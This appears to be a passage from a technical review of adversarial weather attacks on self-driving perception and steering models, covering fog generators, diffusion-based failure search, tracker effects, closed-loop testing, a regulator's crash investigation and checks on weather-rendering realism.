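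The middle case matches the raindrop generator, where ten steps of 0.05 can shift each of the 64 numbers by half a standard deviation. A random draw lands 4 standard deviations out about once in 30,000 tries, and 27 standard deviations out effectively never. With many independent parameters, gradients are powerful because they reach weather that the renderer would almost never produce by chance. Kang and colleagues' random search is consistent with this, since 1,000 tries per image did little damage compared with gradients.

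Gradients may not be worth using when an attack has only a few parameters. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched over six pose parameters for positions and rotations of 3D objects that fool a classifier. The gradients from their differentiable renderer were noisy, and searching with them mostly worked worse than random search. An ordinary renderer was also several orders of magnitude faster, so a tester could try many more poses in the same time.

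Searching without gradients also makes it easier to impose a plausibility constraint, because the program can reject weather that breaks a rule. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) gives such constraints as a main reason to use evolutionary search. Another reason to search without gradients is lack of access to the target's gradients. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) uses black-box search for this reason to place Perlin-noise clouds in satellite images.

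Random draws can also help to show whether a failure could plausibly occur in real weather, which no gradient attack does. If a detector fails in none of 100 random snowfalls rendered on a scene, probably less than 3% of the snow that the renderer produces would make it fail on that scene. To estimate the rate for real winters, a tester would have to sample the renderer's settings at the frequencies found in weather records, which none of these studies does.

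## Attacks on steering models and evidence from whole driving systems

A steering model takes a camera image and predicts how far to turn the steering wheel, so its errors are closer to driving errors than a classifier's are. In 2020, Machiraju and Balasubramanian attacked two such models with fog generated by a neural network. They measured the errors on single recorded images, so their results don't show whether a car would have left its lane.

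### Fog learned from photographs

The network is a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. One generator, $\phi_{AB}$, turns clear road images into foggy ones, and another, $\phi_{BA}$, turns foggy images into clear ones. Two further networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generators learn to produce images that these networks classify as real. A cycle-consistency loss penalises differences between a clear image and the version translated to foggy and back, so that $\phi_{BA}(\phi_{AB}(x)) \approx x$. Without this loss, $\phi_{AB}$ could turn every clear image into the same realistic foggy image.

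Machiraju and Balasubramanian add a term for the attack. If $N$ is the steering model and $x$ a clear image, the losses are

$$L_{\text{regress}} = \theta - \big|N(\phi_{AB}(x)) - N(x)\big|, \qquad L_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CycleGAN}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{regress}}.$$

Minimising the total pushes the steering prediction in fog away from the prediction in clear weather while keeping the fog realistic. As in other white-box attacks, the gradient passes back through the steering model and into the generator, but here the optimiser adjusts the generator's weights, which are the same for every image. After training, the generator can add adversarial fog to a new image in one pass.

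The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2; at 0.5, the attack term ruined the images. The parameter $\theta$, set to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), is supposed to be the minimum deviation, but the formula doesn't enforce it. Because $\theta$ is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient, and the loss keeps falling however far the prediction moves. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that $\theta = 0$ spoiled the images and $\theta = 1$ slowed training. Under the published formula, those runs should differ only by chance, so either the reported differences were due to chance or the code doesn't match the formula. Using $\max(0, L_{\text{regress}})$ would make $\theta$ a threshold and remove the reward for going beyond it.

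The clear images come from a driving dataset recorded by Sully Chen. Machiraju and Balasubramanian took every twelfth frame, about 3,700 in all, and paired this collection with a similar number of photographs from Foggy Zurich, a set taken in real fog. They cropped the foggy photographs to remove the wiper and dashboard, then shrank all the images to 128 by 128 pixels.

The two steering models are AutoPilot, which extends an NVIDIA network, and a network by the driver-assistance company Comma AI. On clear test images, their mean squared errors are 0.045 and 0.055, which correspond to typical errors of 0.21 and 0.23 radians.

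### What the deviation of 1 radian measures

Machiraju and Balasubramanian compared steering predictions for each image under two kinds of fog, one from an ordinary CycleGAN and one from a CycleGAN trained with the attack term. They report that the predictions differed by an average of nearly 1 radian, or about 57 degrees of steering-wheel angle. They repeated the test with DistanceGAN, a related network that is also trained to preserve the distances between pairs of images.

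| Generator | AutoPilot, radians | Comma AI, radians |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 1.09 ± 0.90 | 0.76 ± 0.70 |
| DistanceGAN | 1.31 ± 0.50 | 0.58 ± 0.54 |

The comparison shows that the attack term changes the predictions a lot, but not whether adversarial fog moves them further from the clear prediction than ordinary fog does. The usual random-weather control would measure both distances. If the model predicts 0 radians on a clear image, 0.9 under ordinary fog and −0.2 under adversarial fog, the table would record a deviation of 1.1, even though the prediction under adversarial fog is closer to the clear one.

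A separate experiment suggests that ordinary CycleGAN fog already causes much of the deviation. Before any retraining, the adversarial fog caused deviations of 1.81 radians for AutoPilot and 1.88 for Comma AI. The paper doesn't say what these deviations are measured from, but it is probably either the clear prediction or the correct angle. With either reference, the deviation under adversarial fog can't exceed the deviation under ordinary fog plus the difference between the predictions under the two fogs. If the two experiments used comparable images, ordinary fog must therefore shift AutoPilot by at least $1.81 - 1.09 = 0.72$ radians on average, and Comma AI by at least $1.88 - 0.76 = 1.12$. Optimising the fog would then account for at most about 60% of AutoPilot's deviation and 40% of Comma AI's.

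### Whether the generator changed the road

An attack on a steering model is adversarial only if a person would still steer the same way. The scattering equation guarantees this up to a point, because it can fade a lane marking but can't move it. A CycleGAN redraws every pixel, and at 128 by 128 pixels a distant lane marking is only a pixel or two wide, so a small change could erase or bend it.

Cycle consistency is the main safeguard against this, but it is weak because it requires only that the second generator can recover the clear image. The first generator can meet that requirement by leaving faint traces of the original road in the fog, even if the visible road looks different. Machiraju and Balasubramanian similarly warn that a dominant attack term might produce blank images, which would change the steering prediction without showing a road.

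The two fogs differ enough that this question remains open. For AutoPilot, ordinary and adversarial CycleGAN fog have a mean squared difference of 803 on the 0–255 scale, or typically about 28 grey levels per pixel. Gao and colleagues limited their pixel-noise attacks to 10 grey levels. An average over the whole image doesn't show whether the difference is in the air, the trees or the lane markings.

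Volunteers rated the realism of the fog, but they had never seen the clear images, so they couldn't tell whether the road had changed. A better check would show people the clear and foggy versions separately, ask them to mark the lane or turn a wheel, and discard any image for which the answers differ between versions.

### Failures found with a diffusion model

In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) used a more recent kind of generator, a diffusion model, against object detectors. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt, until a picture forms. They used a version that repaints only a chosen part of a photograph. A segmentation model outlines the vehicle, and the diffusion model then replaces everything else with, say, a snowy road or a dust storm.

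At each step, the program adjusts the noise $\epsilon$ to increase the detector's loss $L_{\text{od}}$:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} = \epsilon + \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{od}}}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \epsilon},$$

where $z_t$ is the partly finished image in the model's internal representation and $\eta$ is the step size. The chain rule works as it does for a weather formula, with the diffusion model as the renderer and its noise in place of weather parameters.

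In 6.58% of the generated images, the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or reported objects that weren't there. This matches 5 failures among the 76 generated car images that Zarei and colleagues analysed. With so few images, the underlying rate could be from about 2% to 15%. Some detection errors would also occur without guidance, so measuring how much guidance adds would require the failure rate for the same prompts with guidance turned off.

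Keeping the vehicle's pixels unchanged ensures that any new error comes from the surroundings, but it also means there is no fog between the camera and the vehicle. In real fog, a car 30 m away fades along with the road beside it. In these images the car stays perfectly clear, so the test leaves out the main way fog hides a vehicle. The test also changes the road, vegetation and lighting along with the weather, and Zarei and colleagues found uneven road markings and unnatural objects in some of the images.

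They also turned failure images into short videos with another generator and found that the errors persisted. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the generator uses the failure image as its first frame and is designed to keep later frames consistent with it.

Learned generators can reproduce effects that most formulas omit, such as flat light under cloud or the sheen of a wet road, but they lack readable weather parameters. A tester can't set a CycleGAN to keep visibility above 100 m or look up a diffusion model's noise values in weather records. After a successful attack, the engineer must work out what in the image caused the error, whereas a formula-based attack shows which density or drop positions were responsible.

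### How long a steering error must last

All the errors so far occurred on separate images, and a single wrong steering prediction hardly moves a car. In a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase and a 15:1 steering ratio, a steering-wheel error of 1 radian puts the front wheels off by 3.8 degrees, enough to put the car on a circle with a radius of about 42 m. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, the car drifts sideways by less than 3 mm during one frame. If the error continues and the car has 85 cm of free space on each side, it crosses the lane line after about 0.6 seconds, or 18 frames. A real car needs longer because the steering wheel takes time to turn.

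The errors must also stay in the same direction from frame to frame. The loss used by Machiraju and Balasubramanian rewards any large deviation, left or right, and the generator treats each frame separately. If the prediction swings left in one frame and right in the next, the errors largely cancel. The published averages are of absolute deviations, so they don't show whether this happens. Running the generator on consecutive frames and averaging the signed errors over half a second would show whether they cancel, without a simulator.

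### What tracking and braking absorb

A car that relies on an object detector has further protection because other software combines the detections over time. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how much this protects against published attacks that print a pattern on a stop sign to make a detector miss it. The rest of the driving system would handle detections missed because of weather in much the same way.

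They printed full-size signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them along a car's path, at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. In a driving simulator, they randomly dropped the car's detections to match the measured rates. The remaining detections went to a tracker, which estimates where each object is from its past positions, and then to a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software. Standard controllers handled the steering and braking.

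None of the original attacks made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs for each combination. Yet the strongest attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against its detector.

Even that rate is mostly due to distance. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO v2, never finds an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 m. The unaltered sign's miss rate, averaged the same way, is 66.4%, so the printed pattern adds only about 5 percentage points.

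The tracker filters out most of the remaining errors. With Apollo's settings, it starts following an object after 4 consecutive detections and drops it only after 6 consecutive misses. Under one attack, for example, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake. If misses are independent across frames, the chance of missing the sign in any particular six consecutive frames is $0.096^6$, or less than one in a million.

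Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attack methods to account for the car's motion and braking. A stop sign looks small for most of the approach and large only at the end, so they trained the pattern on sign sizes in the proportions that a moving camera sees. They also concentrated on distances beyond the braking point, because a car that first detects the sign after that point can't stop in time. Each table cell gives the original attack's percentage first and the redesigned attack's second. A dash marks a speed that they excluded because the car also ran unaltered signs.

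| Detector | Success against detector | Runs the sign at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2 / 87.8 | 0 / 100 | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3 / 70.4 | 0 / 40 | 0 / 100 | – |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0 / 62.3 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 80 | 0 / 100 |

(The 10% for YOLO v5 needed an extra term that makes the pattern smoother.)

An attack with an average success rate of 62.3% made the car run the stop sign every time at 35 mph, while one with 71.2% never did. The average success rate therefore predicts driving errors poorly, because they depend on where and in what order the misses occur. The stop-sign result doesn't apply to every object. Wang and colleagues tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians and found that it caused collisions in 47% of runs on average. Their redesign raised this to 82%.

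### Why weather may be harder to absorb

Wang and colleagues' simulation draws misses independently for each frame. That may suit snow or rain near the lens, since the flakes or drops in front of an object change within a few frames, but fog lasts longer. If a detector misses half its frames at random, it has only a 1.6% chance of missing every frame in a particular run of six. A fog bank that caused the same number of misses in one unbroken stretch longer than six frames would certainly make the tracker lose the object.

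Speed also matters. At a visibility of 50 m, an object 20 m away keeps about 30% of its contrast, which may be enough for a car travelling at 35 mph to stop for a sign. At 60 mph, a car that decelerates at 6 m/s² has to start braking about 60 m away, where less than 3% of the contrast remains.

Rain also lengthens the braking distance, an effect that no image renderer models. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), a study of hidden triggers in driving software, represents rain by lowering the coefficient of friction between tyres and road from 0.9 to 0.5. At 35 mph, the shortest possible stopping distance rises from about 14 m to 25 m, so the car has to detect obstacles from farther away, where detectors are less reliable. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with weaker braking. One of their original attacks had caused no violations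 with harder braking, but when they limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, it made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

### Weather as a test condition in ALLUDE

Tests of other attacks also include weather, but as a background that the optimiser can't change. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) built a system that optimises the surface texture of objects such as cars, benches and traffic lights so that a detector misses them. The system has nine preset conditions: clear weather at noon, at dusk and at night, and rain and fog at three intensities each.

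ALLUDE renders its weather in Unreal Engine, a game engine that provides no gradients, and uses a separate differentiable renderer, Mitsuba 3, to calculate how to change the texture. The optimiser therefore has no gradient for the rain or fog, and it can't search for harmful weather without further development.

In their first experiment, Phute and colleagues sampled 100 of 5,400 combinations of object, camera path, weather, detector and optimiser. They excluded 14 because the detector missed the object even with its normal texture, and the attack succeeded in 40 of the other 86. The type of object and the camera path made a significant difference, but the weather did not ($p = 0.84$).

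This doesn't mean weather is harmless to detectors. The attack could adapt to the weather, because it optimised each texture for the same weather in which the texture was then tested. The 14 excluded combinations were those in which the conditions had already hidden the object. And with fewer than ten combinations per weather preset, only a large difference would have been detectable.

The second experiment kept the textures fixed and changed the weather around one car, seen by a fixed camera. The table gives the average precision of the detector, DETR, for the car, where 1 means reliable detection and 0 means none. Phute and colleagues optimised the last texture against DETR.

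| Weather | Ordinary paint | Random texture | Optimised texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Clear, dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Clear, night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rain: light, medium, heavy | 1.00 in each | 0.53, 0.10, 0.03 | 0.00 in each |
| Fog: light, medium, heavy | 1.00 in each | 1.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00 in each |

The optimised texture hides the car in every condition, but at night, in heavy rain and in heavy fog a random texture does almost as well. The detector finds an ordinary car in heavy fog and a randomly textured one at noon, but the fog and the random texture together defeat it. A test that varies one factor at a time would miss such combinations, although this evidence comes from only one car model and one detector.

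A moving camera weakened the attack much more than a change of weather did. With the camera circling the car or flying past, the detector's precision for the optimised texture rose from 0 to between 0.76 and 0.95. Attacks that optimise weather for a single frame may weaken in the same way, because a driving car's viewpoint changes constantly.

### Driving tests with the loop closed

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded images, and its predictions do not affect the images that follow. In a closed-loop test, the predictions steer a simulated car, so a steering error changes the next camera image. The car may recover from a small error, or it may drift to a position absent from the model's training data and make worse errors there.

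Some recent closed-loop studies include weather and others include attacks. *GSRAIN* (2026) tests UniAD, a system that plans a path directly from camera images, in clear weather and at three rain intensities. The car has to react to another vehicle that cuts in or stands still ahead. The study does not optimise the rain. *AD²* (2026) attacks two driving models in closed loop and measures route completion, traffic violations and distance from the lane centre, but its attacks do not use weather. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) optimises the path of a surrounding vehicle. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats snow, rain, fog and sunlight as natural changes in the data, separately from adversarial attacks.

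A limited literature search in December 2026 found no closed-loop test with optimised weather, though one may exist.

Such a test would look for a single weather setting $w$ that drives the car off course over many time steps:

$$\max_{w \in W} \sum_t |e_t|, \qquad s_{t+1} = \kappa\big(s_t,\; N(R(I(s_t), w))\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the car's position, heading and speed, $e_t$ is its distance from the lane centre, and $I(s_t)$ is the clear view from its current position. The function $\kappa$ moves the car according to the steering model's prediction. Since $w$ stays the same throughout, the optimiser can't choose a new pattern for every frame and has to find weather that causes errors that add up.

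Gradients can be used only if every part of the chain is differentiable. Li and colleagues point out that the standard simplified model of a car's motion already is, so gradients can pass back through a whole sequence of steps. The clear view $I(s_t)$ is harder because the program must also calculate how the image changes as the car moves. Driving scenes reconstructed from recordings allow this calculation, but ordinary game engines don't.

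A tester could also search without gradients by describing the weather with a few numbers, such as visibility, rainfall rate and the direction of the sun. Random or evolutionary search works well with so few parameters, and people could still interpret the settings. Each try would require a complete simulated drive, so a thousand tries would take a lot of computation but be feasible. *GSRAIN* already has most of the necessary parts, and its three fixed rain intensities could serve as the control.

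### Crashes in natural fog, glare and dust

Real crashes show that camera-based driving systems can fail in ordinary conditions that no optimiser chose. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that detects the road ahead with cameras alone. The investigation began in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026, there had been nine such crashes, including one fatal crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

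That month NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July the regulator asked Tesla for more data, and by early December 2026 there was no news of a recall or a closed case.

In the additional crashes that NHTSA identified from Tesla's responses, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A tracker can't compensate for such failures, because the poor visibility lasted too long or began too early. The nine crashes don't give a failure rate, since the distance driven in such conditions is unknown and NHTSA suspects that some crashes went unreported. The crashes also involved sun glare, which none of the fog, rain and snow renderers simulates.

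The suspected defect is the lack of a timely warning. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect that its cameras were impaired or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The weather attacks score only a model's predictions, so an error counts the same whether or not the system warns the driver. A test of driver safety would also have to record whether the system detected the poor visibility, and how many seconds before the crash it did so.

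In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility range or fog density for each distance. Researchers who use a fog renderer with metric depth to attack a driving system could report results in the same terms, such as the greatest visibility at which the optimiser can still make the system miss a stopped car.

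## How the realism of rendered weather is checked

A visibility figure in metres is useful only if the rendered fog affects a camera as real fog would at that visibility. Attack studies rarely test this. Most check whether their weather looks real to people or scores well on an automatic quality measure, which shows at most that it looks plausible. Researchers who build weather renderers for other purposes have gone further with geometry and motion, and some can set the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour.

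### Human raters

Zhai and colleagues asked 30 students to rate 60 rainy images on a five-point scale. Ten images came from each of six sources: their own optimised rain, a physics-based rain renderer, and four synthetic rain datasets for training rain-removal software. The optimised rain and the physics-based rain received similarly high ratings, and the four datasets received lower ones.

Beating those collections is weak evidence of realism. For *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, 35 people rated 30 images, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the four collections scored 0.41, 0.31 and 0.12, while the paper's own rain scored 0.57 and real photographs scored 0.78. Zhai and colleagues didn't show their raters real photographs, but if the two groups of raters had similar standards, the optimised rain looked about as real as the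 physics-based rain and clearly less real than a photograph.

Ten images per source is also a small sample. If the average ratings of individual images vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two sources is uncertain by about half a point either way, however many people rate each image. When Zhai and colleagues compared examples directly, they thought the physics-based rain looked more realistic than their own, but the ratings barely show this difference.

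The study also doesn't include unoptimised rain from the same generator. That comparison would have shown whether optimisation made the rain look less real, which matters more for an attack than how the rain compares with other researchers' rain.

Raters can judge motion if they see video. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoWeather4D*, showed 12 people pairs of edited driving videos and asked them to choose the better one, partly for realism and partly for steady backgrounds and continuous movement of the weather. Their system won 82.6% of its comparisons, and one rival, Video-P2P, won none. The five published win rates average 50%, which is consistent with every system meeting every other equally often. If they did, AutoWeather4D won about 77% of its comparisons with the other three rivals. These results only rank the systems, and the study included no real footage of bad weather,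 so even the winner could look obviously artificial.

### What automatic scores measure

NIQE, the quality score that Gao and colleagues used for AdvHaze, compares the fine brightness variations in an image with those in a collection of clean photographs. For each pixel of brightness $I$, on a scale from 0 to 255, it computes

$$\hat I = \frac{I-\mu}{\sigma+1},$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness of the surrounding few pixels and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. In clean photographs, these values and the products of neighbouring values follow curves with a characteristic shape. NIQE fits the curves to many patches of the image at two scales, then measures how far the fitted numbers lie from those of the clean collection. Noise, blur and compression change the curves and so worsen the score.

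Smooth haze hardly changes them. Within a window of a few pixels the haze is nearly uniform, so it turns $I$ into $tI + A(1-t)$. The added light $A(1-t)$ raises the pixel and the local average equally and cancels out, while the standard deviation shrinks to $t\sigma$. The result is

$$\hat H = \frac{t\,(I-\mu)}{t\sigma+1} = \frac{I-\mu}{\sigma+1/t}.$$

With $\sigma = 20$ and $t = 0.5$, the denominator rises from 21 to 22, so haze that removes half the contrast changes these values by only about 5%. Smooth adversarial noise also cancels out, because it adds nearly the same amount to every pixel in the window. NIQE can't distinguish the two because neither changes the values it uses by much. This would explain why the blotchy TI-MI-FGSM noise scored as well as haze. NIQE also discards colour. A recolouring attack scored around 5, about the same as haze, even though Gao and colleagues saw that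 it turned leaves an unnatural red.

Rain and snow have the opposite problem, because sharp bright specks look like noise even when they are real. *muSync-GS* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates driving videos with DOVER, another measure that needs no reference image. The general video editor VACE scored 0.368 and the paper's own system scored 0.180. The paper points out that particles, reflections and poor visibility can lower such a score, which favours editors that add less weather. This explanation defends the paper's own system, but it also follows from how these measures work.

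Sang, Qian and colleagues (2025) say in *Weather-Magician* that no well-established measure of weather realism exists. They tried a video-quality score from 1 to 5 on the output of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It scored between 3.3 and 4.0 even though it kept changing the objects in the scene from one view to the next.

Another kind of score compares a set of rendered images with a set of real bad-weather photographs. This measures realism more directly, but the result also depends on where the photographs come from. Sang and colleagues used one such score, where lower is better. Their fog scored 1.40, better than three other methods. Their snow scored 3.30, worse than both methods it was compared with, and they attribute this partly to differences in style and colour between their scenes and the real snowy ones.

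*GSRAIN* reports a similar score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, of 149.09, against 155.71 and 157.94 for two other methods. The comparison covers only the wet, gloomy look of the scene, before the renderer adds any raindrops. The whole dataset contains 161 rainy photographs, too few to reliably estimate the correlations among 2,048 image features that the score normally compares, so the 7-point gap between *GSRAIN* and the closest other method may be due to chance.

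A good score of this kind would not validate an attack, because it describes a whole set of images. An optimised image is meant to be exceptional, so it could look quite unlike real weather without changing the average much.

### Staged rain

Zhai and colleagues recreated their simulated rain with a watering can. They photographed a scene and optimised the rain parameters for that photograph. They then poured water from above, adjusting the amount to match the simulated rain and using an electric fan to match its slant. The object detector Faster R-CNN failed on both the simulated and the real version.

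The staged rain matched only those two overall properties. Nobody can put a falling drop at a chosen pixel, and Zhai and colleagues say they could not reproduce the kernels, which set the brightness along each streak. The experiment therefore left out the brightness values, which the tests with very short streaks suggested give the attack most of its strength. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions don't look very similar.

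There is also no comparison with untuned water. The detector might have failed just as often with the fan switched off. A better version would film the same scene for a minute at the optimised settings and for a minute at several others, then report the share of frames with errors at each. If the optimised amount and slant caused more errors, that would be real evidence that those settings are harmful. As it stands, the demonstration shows that some falling water can defeat the detector, and it gives no failure rate. (A sticker on the lens would hold a chosen pattern in place, but it would no longer be weather.)

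### What fuller physical models add

Several newer renderers include effects that the attack renderers omit. *RainyGS* (Dai, Ni and colleagues, 2025) simulates water collecting on the ground, and others add measured drop sizes, slippery roads or headlights.

| Renderer | Main additions | How the user sets the weather | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* | drop sizes, streak optics, scene lighting | rainfall in mm per hour | 35 raters, true lighting |
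| RainyGS, by Dai and colleagues | puddles, ripples, reflections, small splashes | density, speed and direction of drops | visual comparison, speed |
| *GSRAIN* | measured drop sizes, learned wet look | 0–13 mm per hour | similarity to real rain photographs, detectors, simulated driving |
| muSync-GS, by Chen and colleagues | tyre grip, camera motion | precipitation in mm per hour | vehicle simulator, 14 real braking events |
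| AutoWeather4D, by Liu and colleagues | puddles, lying snow, headlights, halos in fog | separate settings for each effect | 12 raters, positions of vehicles |

The 2019 rain renderer treats near and far drops separately. Those too far away to cover a pixel form a veil whose transmission is

$$t = e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d},$$

where $R$ is the rainfall in mm per hour and $d$ is the distance, here in kilometres. At 100 m, 91% of an object's light gets through at 5 mm per hour and 65% at 50 mm per hour. The renderer simulates nearer drops one by one if they measure at least 1 mm, with sizes and speeds based on measurements from Ottawa. For each drop it picks the best match from 20 stored streaks, chooses one of ten patterns of wobble, and warps the streak to fit the drop's path.

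The renderer then computes the streak's brightness from the scene. Light passing through the drop counts for 94% and light reflecting off it for 6%. Much of this light comes from outside the photograph, so the renderer has to estimate it. Rain rendered with the estimated lighting looked similar to rain rendered with the true lighting, taken from panoramas.

A formula in *GSRAIN* shows how faint real rain streaks are. A drop of diameter $D$ falling at speed $V$ covers each pixel on its path for a fraction $D/(VT)$ of an exposure lasting $T$. For a 2 mm drop falling at 6.5 m/s and an exposure of 1/100 second, this is about 3%. Even a pure white drop would brighten a pixel showing mid-grey road by less than 0.03 of the brightness range, although a sky much brighter than the camera can record would raise this somewhat. The default limit in the optimised rain is 0.3, at least ten times as much.

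*GSRAIN* also publishes enough numbers to check its calibration. Multiplying the number of drops per cubic metre by the average of volume times falling speed gives the rainfall:

$$R = N\,\frac{\pi}{6}\,\overline{D^3 V}.$$

The published drop counts, size distributions and speeds imply rain rates of about 0.8, 6.6 and 11.0 mm per hour for the settings labelled 1.2, 8.5 and 12.0. The settings are in the right order, but their labels overstate the rain rate by up to 50%. Large drops carry most of the water, so a curve fitted to the number of drops can easily miss some of it. None of the papers on optimised rain attacks gives enough data for even this check.

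In rain, a camera records drops on the windscreen and lens as well as falling drops. von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann concluded from their own tests that falling rain doesn't affect the detection of objects or traffic signs unless it is extremely violent, so they turned to the drops on the glass. Tremblay and colleagues measured losses of about 15% in object detection, but their rain went up to more than 200 mm per hour. If ordinary rain streaks do little harm, an attack that optimises them may exaggerate a minor effect and leave out the drops on the glass.

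Wet roads are another omission, and the optics explain why they matter. RainyGS computes the share of light that a water surface reflects with the approximation

$$F = F_0 + (1-F_0)(1-\cos\phi)^5,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the line of sight and the vertical for a flat puddle. For water, $F_0$ is about 0.02. A camera 1.5 m above the road sees a puddle 5 m ahead at an angle of 73 degrees, where it reflects about 20% of the light. At 20 m the angle is 86 degrees and the share about 68%. A distant puddle can therefore hide a lane marking behind a reflection of the sky or of another car's lights. No arrangement of streaks added to a dry road reproduces this.

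RainyGS builds a height map of the ground to place the water. Each drop that lands adds its volume to the water below, and a simplified fluid simulation spreads the water and makes ripples. Dai and colleagues point out that ripples should bend the reflection of a desk leg. Their renderer shows this, but a commercial video generator missed it. RainyGS can reflect only what is already visible in the picture, so a puddle won't show the underside of a parked lorry. Tremblay and colleagues instead use a neural network to make the scene look wet, then add physically simulated drops. AutoWeather4D adds headlights shining on wet surfaces, but Liu and colleagues say spray from vehicles remains difficult.

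Checks on the accuracy of these renderers vary in quality. In *GSRAIN*, two detectors' confidence in detecting a distant, dark car fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.4 as the rendered rain increased. The paper treats this drop as expected in real rain, but dimming the image might have the same effect. Testing whether the drop is the right size would require photographs of the same scene in real rain of known intensity.

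The driving test has the same weakness. UniAD, the planning model, hit a car that cut in front of it in simulated rain of 8.5 and 12.0 mm per hour, but not in clear weather. Even in clear weather it came within 0.11 seconds of a collision, so a tiny change could have changed the result. With a stationary car ahead, UniAD never collided, and its smallest margin came at the middle rainfall setting rather than the heaviest.

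In muSync-GS, by Chen and colleagues, rain deepens the film of water on the road, which reduces tyre grip and lengthens braking, and the camera moves to match. In five weather cases not used for calibration, its stopping distance differed by 14 cm on average from that of CarSim, a separate vehicle simulator. Chen and colleagues also compared the model's tilt with a real car's during the first half second of 14 braking events, and the typical error was 0.06 degrees. These results support the plausibility of the camera motion but don't confirm the link between rainfall and grip, since they leave measured tyre and road data to future work.

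### Whether gradients reach the weather

RainyGS, GSRAIN, muSync-GS and Weather-Magician all use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids. A program fits the ellipsoids to photographs by gradient descent, so the standard renderer already supplies derivatives for each ellipsoid's position, size, colour and opacity. Because these systems also draw raindrops or snowflakes as ellipsoids, optimising the weather through them would seem easy.

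The gradient often stops before it reaches the weather parameters. RainyGS compares the depth of a drop with that of the surface and draws whichever is nearer, so the gradient doesn't reflect a drop becoming hidden or visible. It also adds a landing drop's volume to a single cell of the height map, so moving the drop within that cell has no effect on the water. Weather-Magician uses hard thresholds to remove flakes that are hidden, distant or dim. An optimiser could still change the brightness of the remaining flakes, but it would get no gradient for moving a flake across a threshold.

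*GSRAIN* converts the rainfall rate into a whole number of drops and draws their sizes at random. To make the wet background, it converts photographs with a neural network and refits the 3D scene to the converted photographs. The paper describes no way for a gradient to pass from the final image back to the rainfall rate. muSync-GS links rainfall to water depth and grip with smooth formulas that would be easy to differentiate. But once snow cover reaches 100%, more snow deepens the visible layer without changing the grip.

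AutoWeather4D edits video using maps of depth, surface direction and material at each pixel instead of Gaussian splatting, then passes the result through a generative model that adds realistic texture. An attack could follow gradients through that model too, but the final image would then depend on what the model learned in training as well as on the physical settings.

An attacker could repair most of these breaks. The program could keep the same random numbers throughout and change drop sizes smoothly with the rainfall. It could also fade in extra drops gradually and split each landing drop's water among the nearest cells. The five papers present their renderers as tools for making scenes, test data or training data, and describe no attacks that use them.

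### What realism costs an attack

A physically accurate renderer limits what the optimiser can change, for example by preventing it from brightening each drop separately. A weaker attack through a more accurate renderer may therefore be more informative than a stronger attack through a less accurate one, because fewer of the errors it causes depend on physically impossible weather.

A second conflict is that computing gradients requires soft edges, while real objects have hard ones. Redrawing the finished weather with sharp edges makes the image more realistic but may remove some of the effect the optimiser relied on. The published success rates don't measure this loss.

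Effects missing from a renderer can make an attack overstate or understate the danger of rain. An optimiser that controls only streaks may make them unrealistically bright, which overstates the danger. The same attack omits reflections and drops on the windscreen, so a wet road at night could still be more harmful than the worst case the optimiser finds.

Computing time limits how much of the physics an attack can simulate. RainyGS takes 0.032 seconds to render a frame, so the 750 steps of the snow attack on optical flow would take 24 seconds per frame, not counting the time to compute gradients. Tracing the reflections fully takes 1.942 seconds per frame, which would raise the total to 24 minutes. Rain or snow slows Weather-Magician from 83 frames per second to 10, because it renders the particles in several layers to handle overlaps. AutoWeather4D needs 171 seconds to add fog to one video,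 so 750 repetitions would take about 36 hours.

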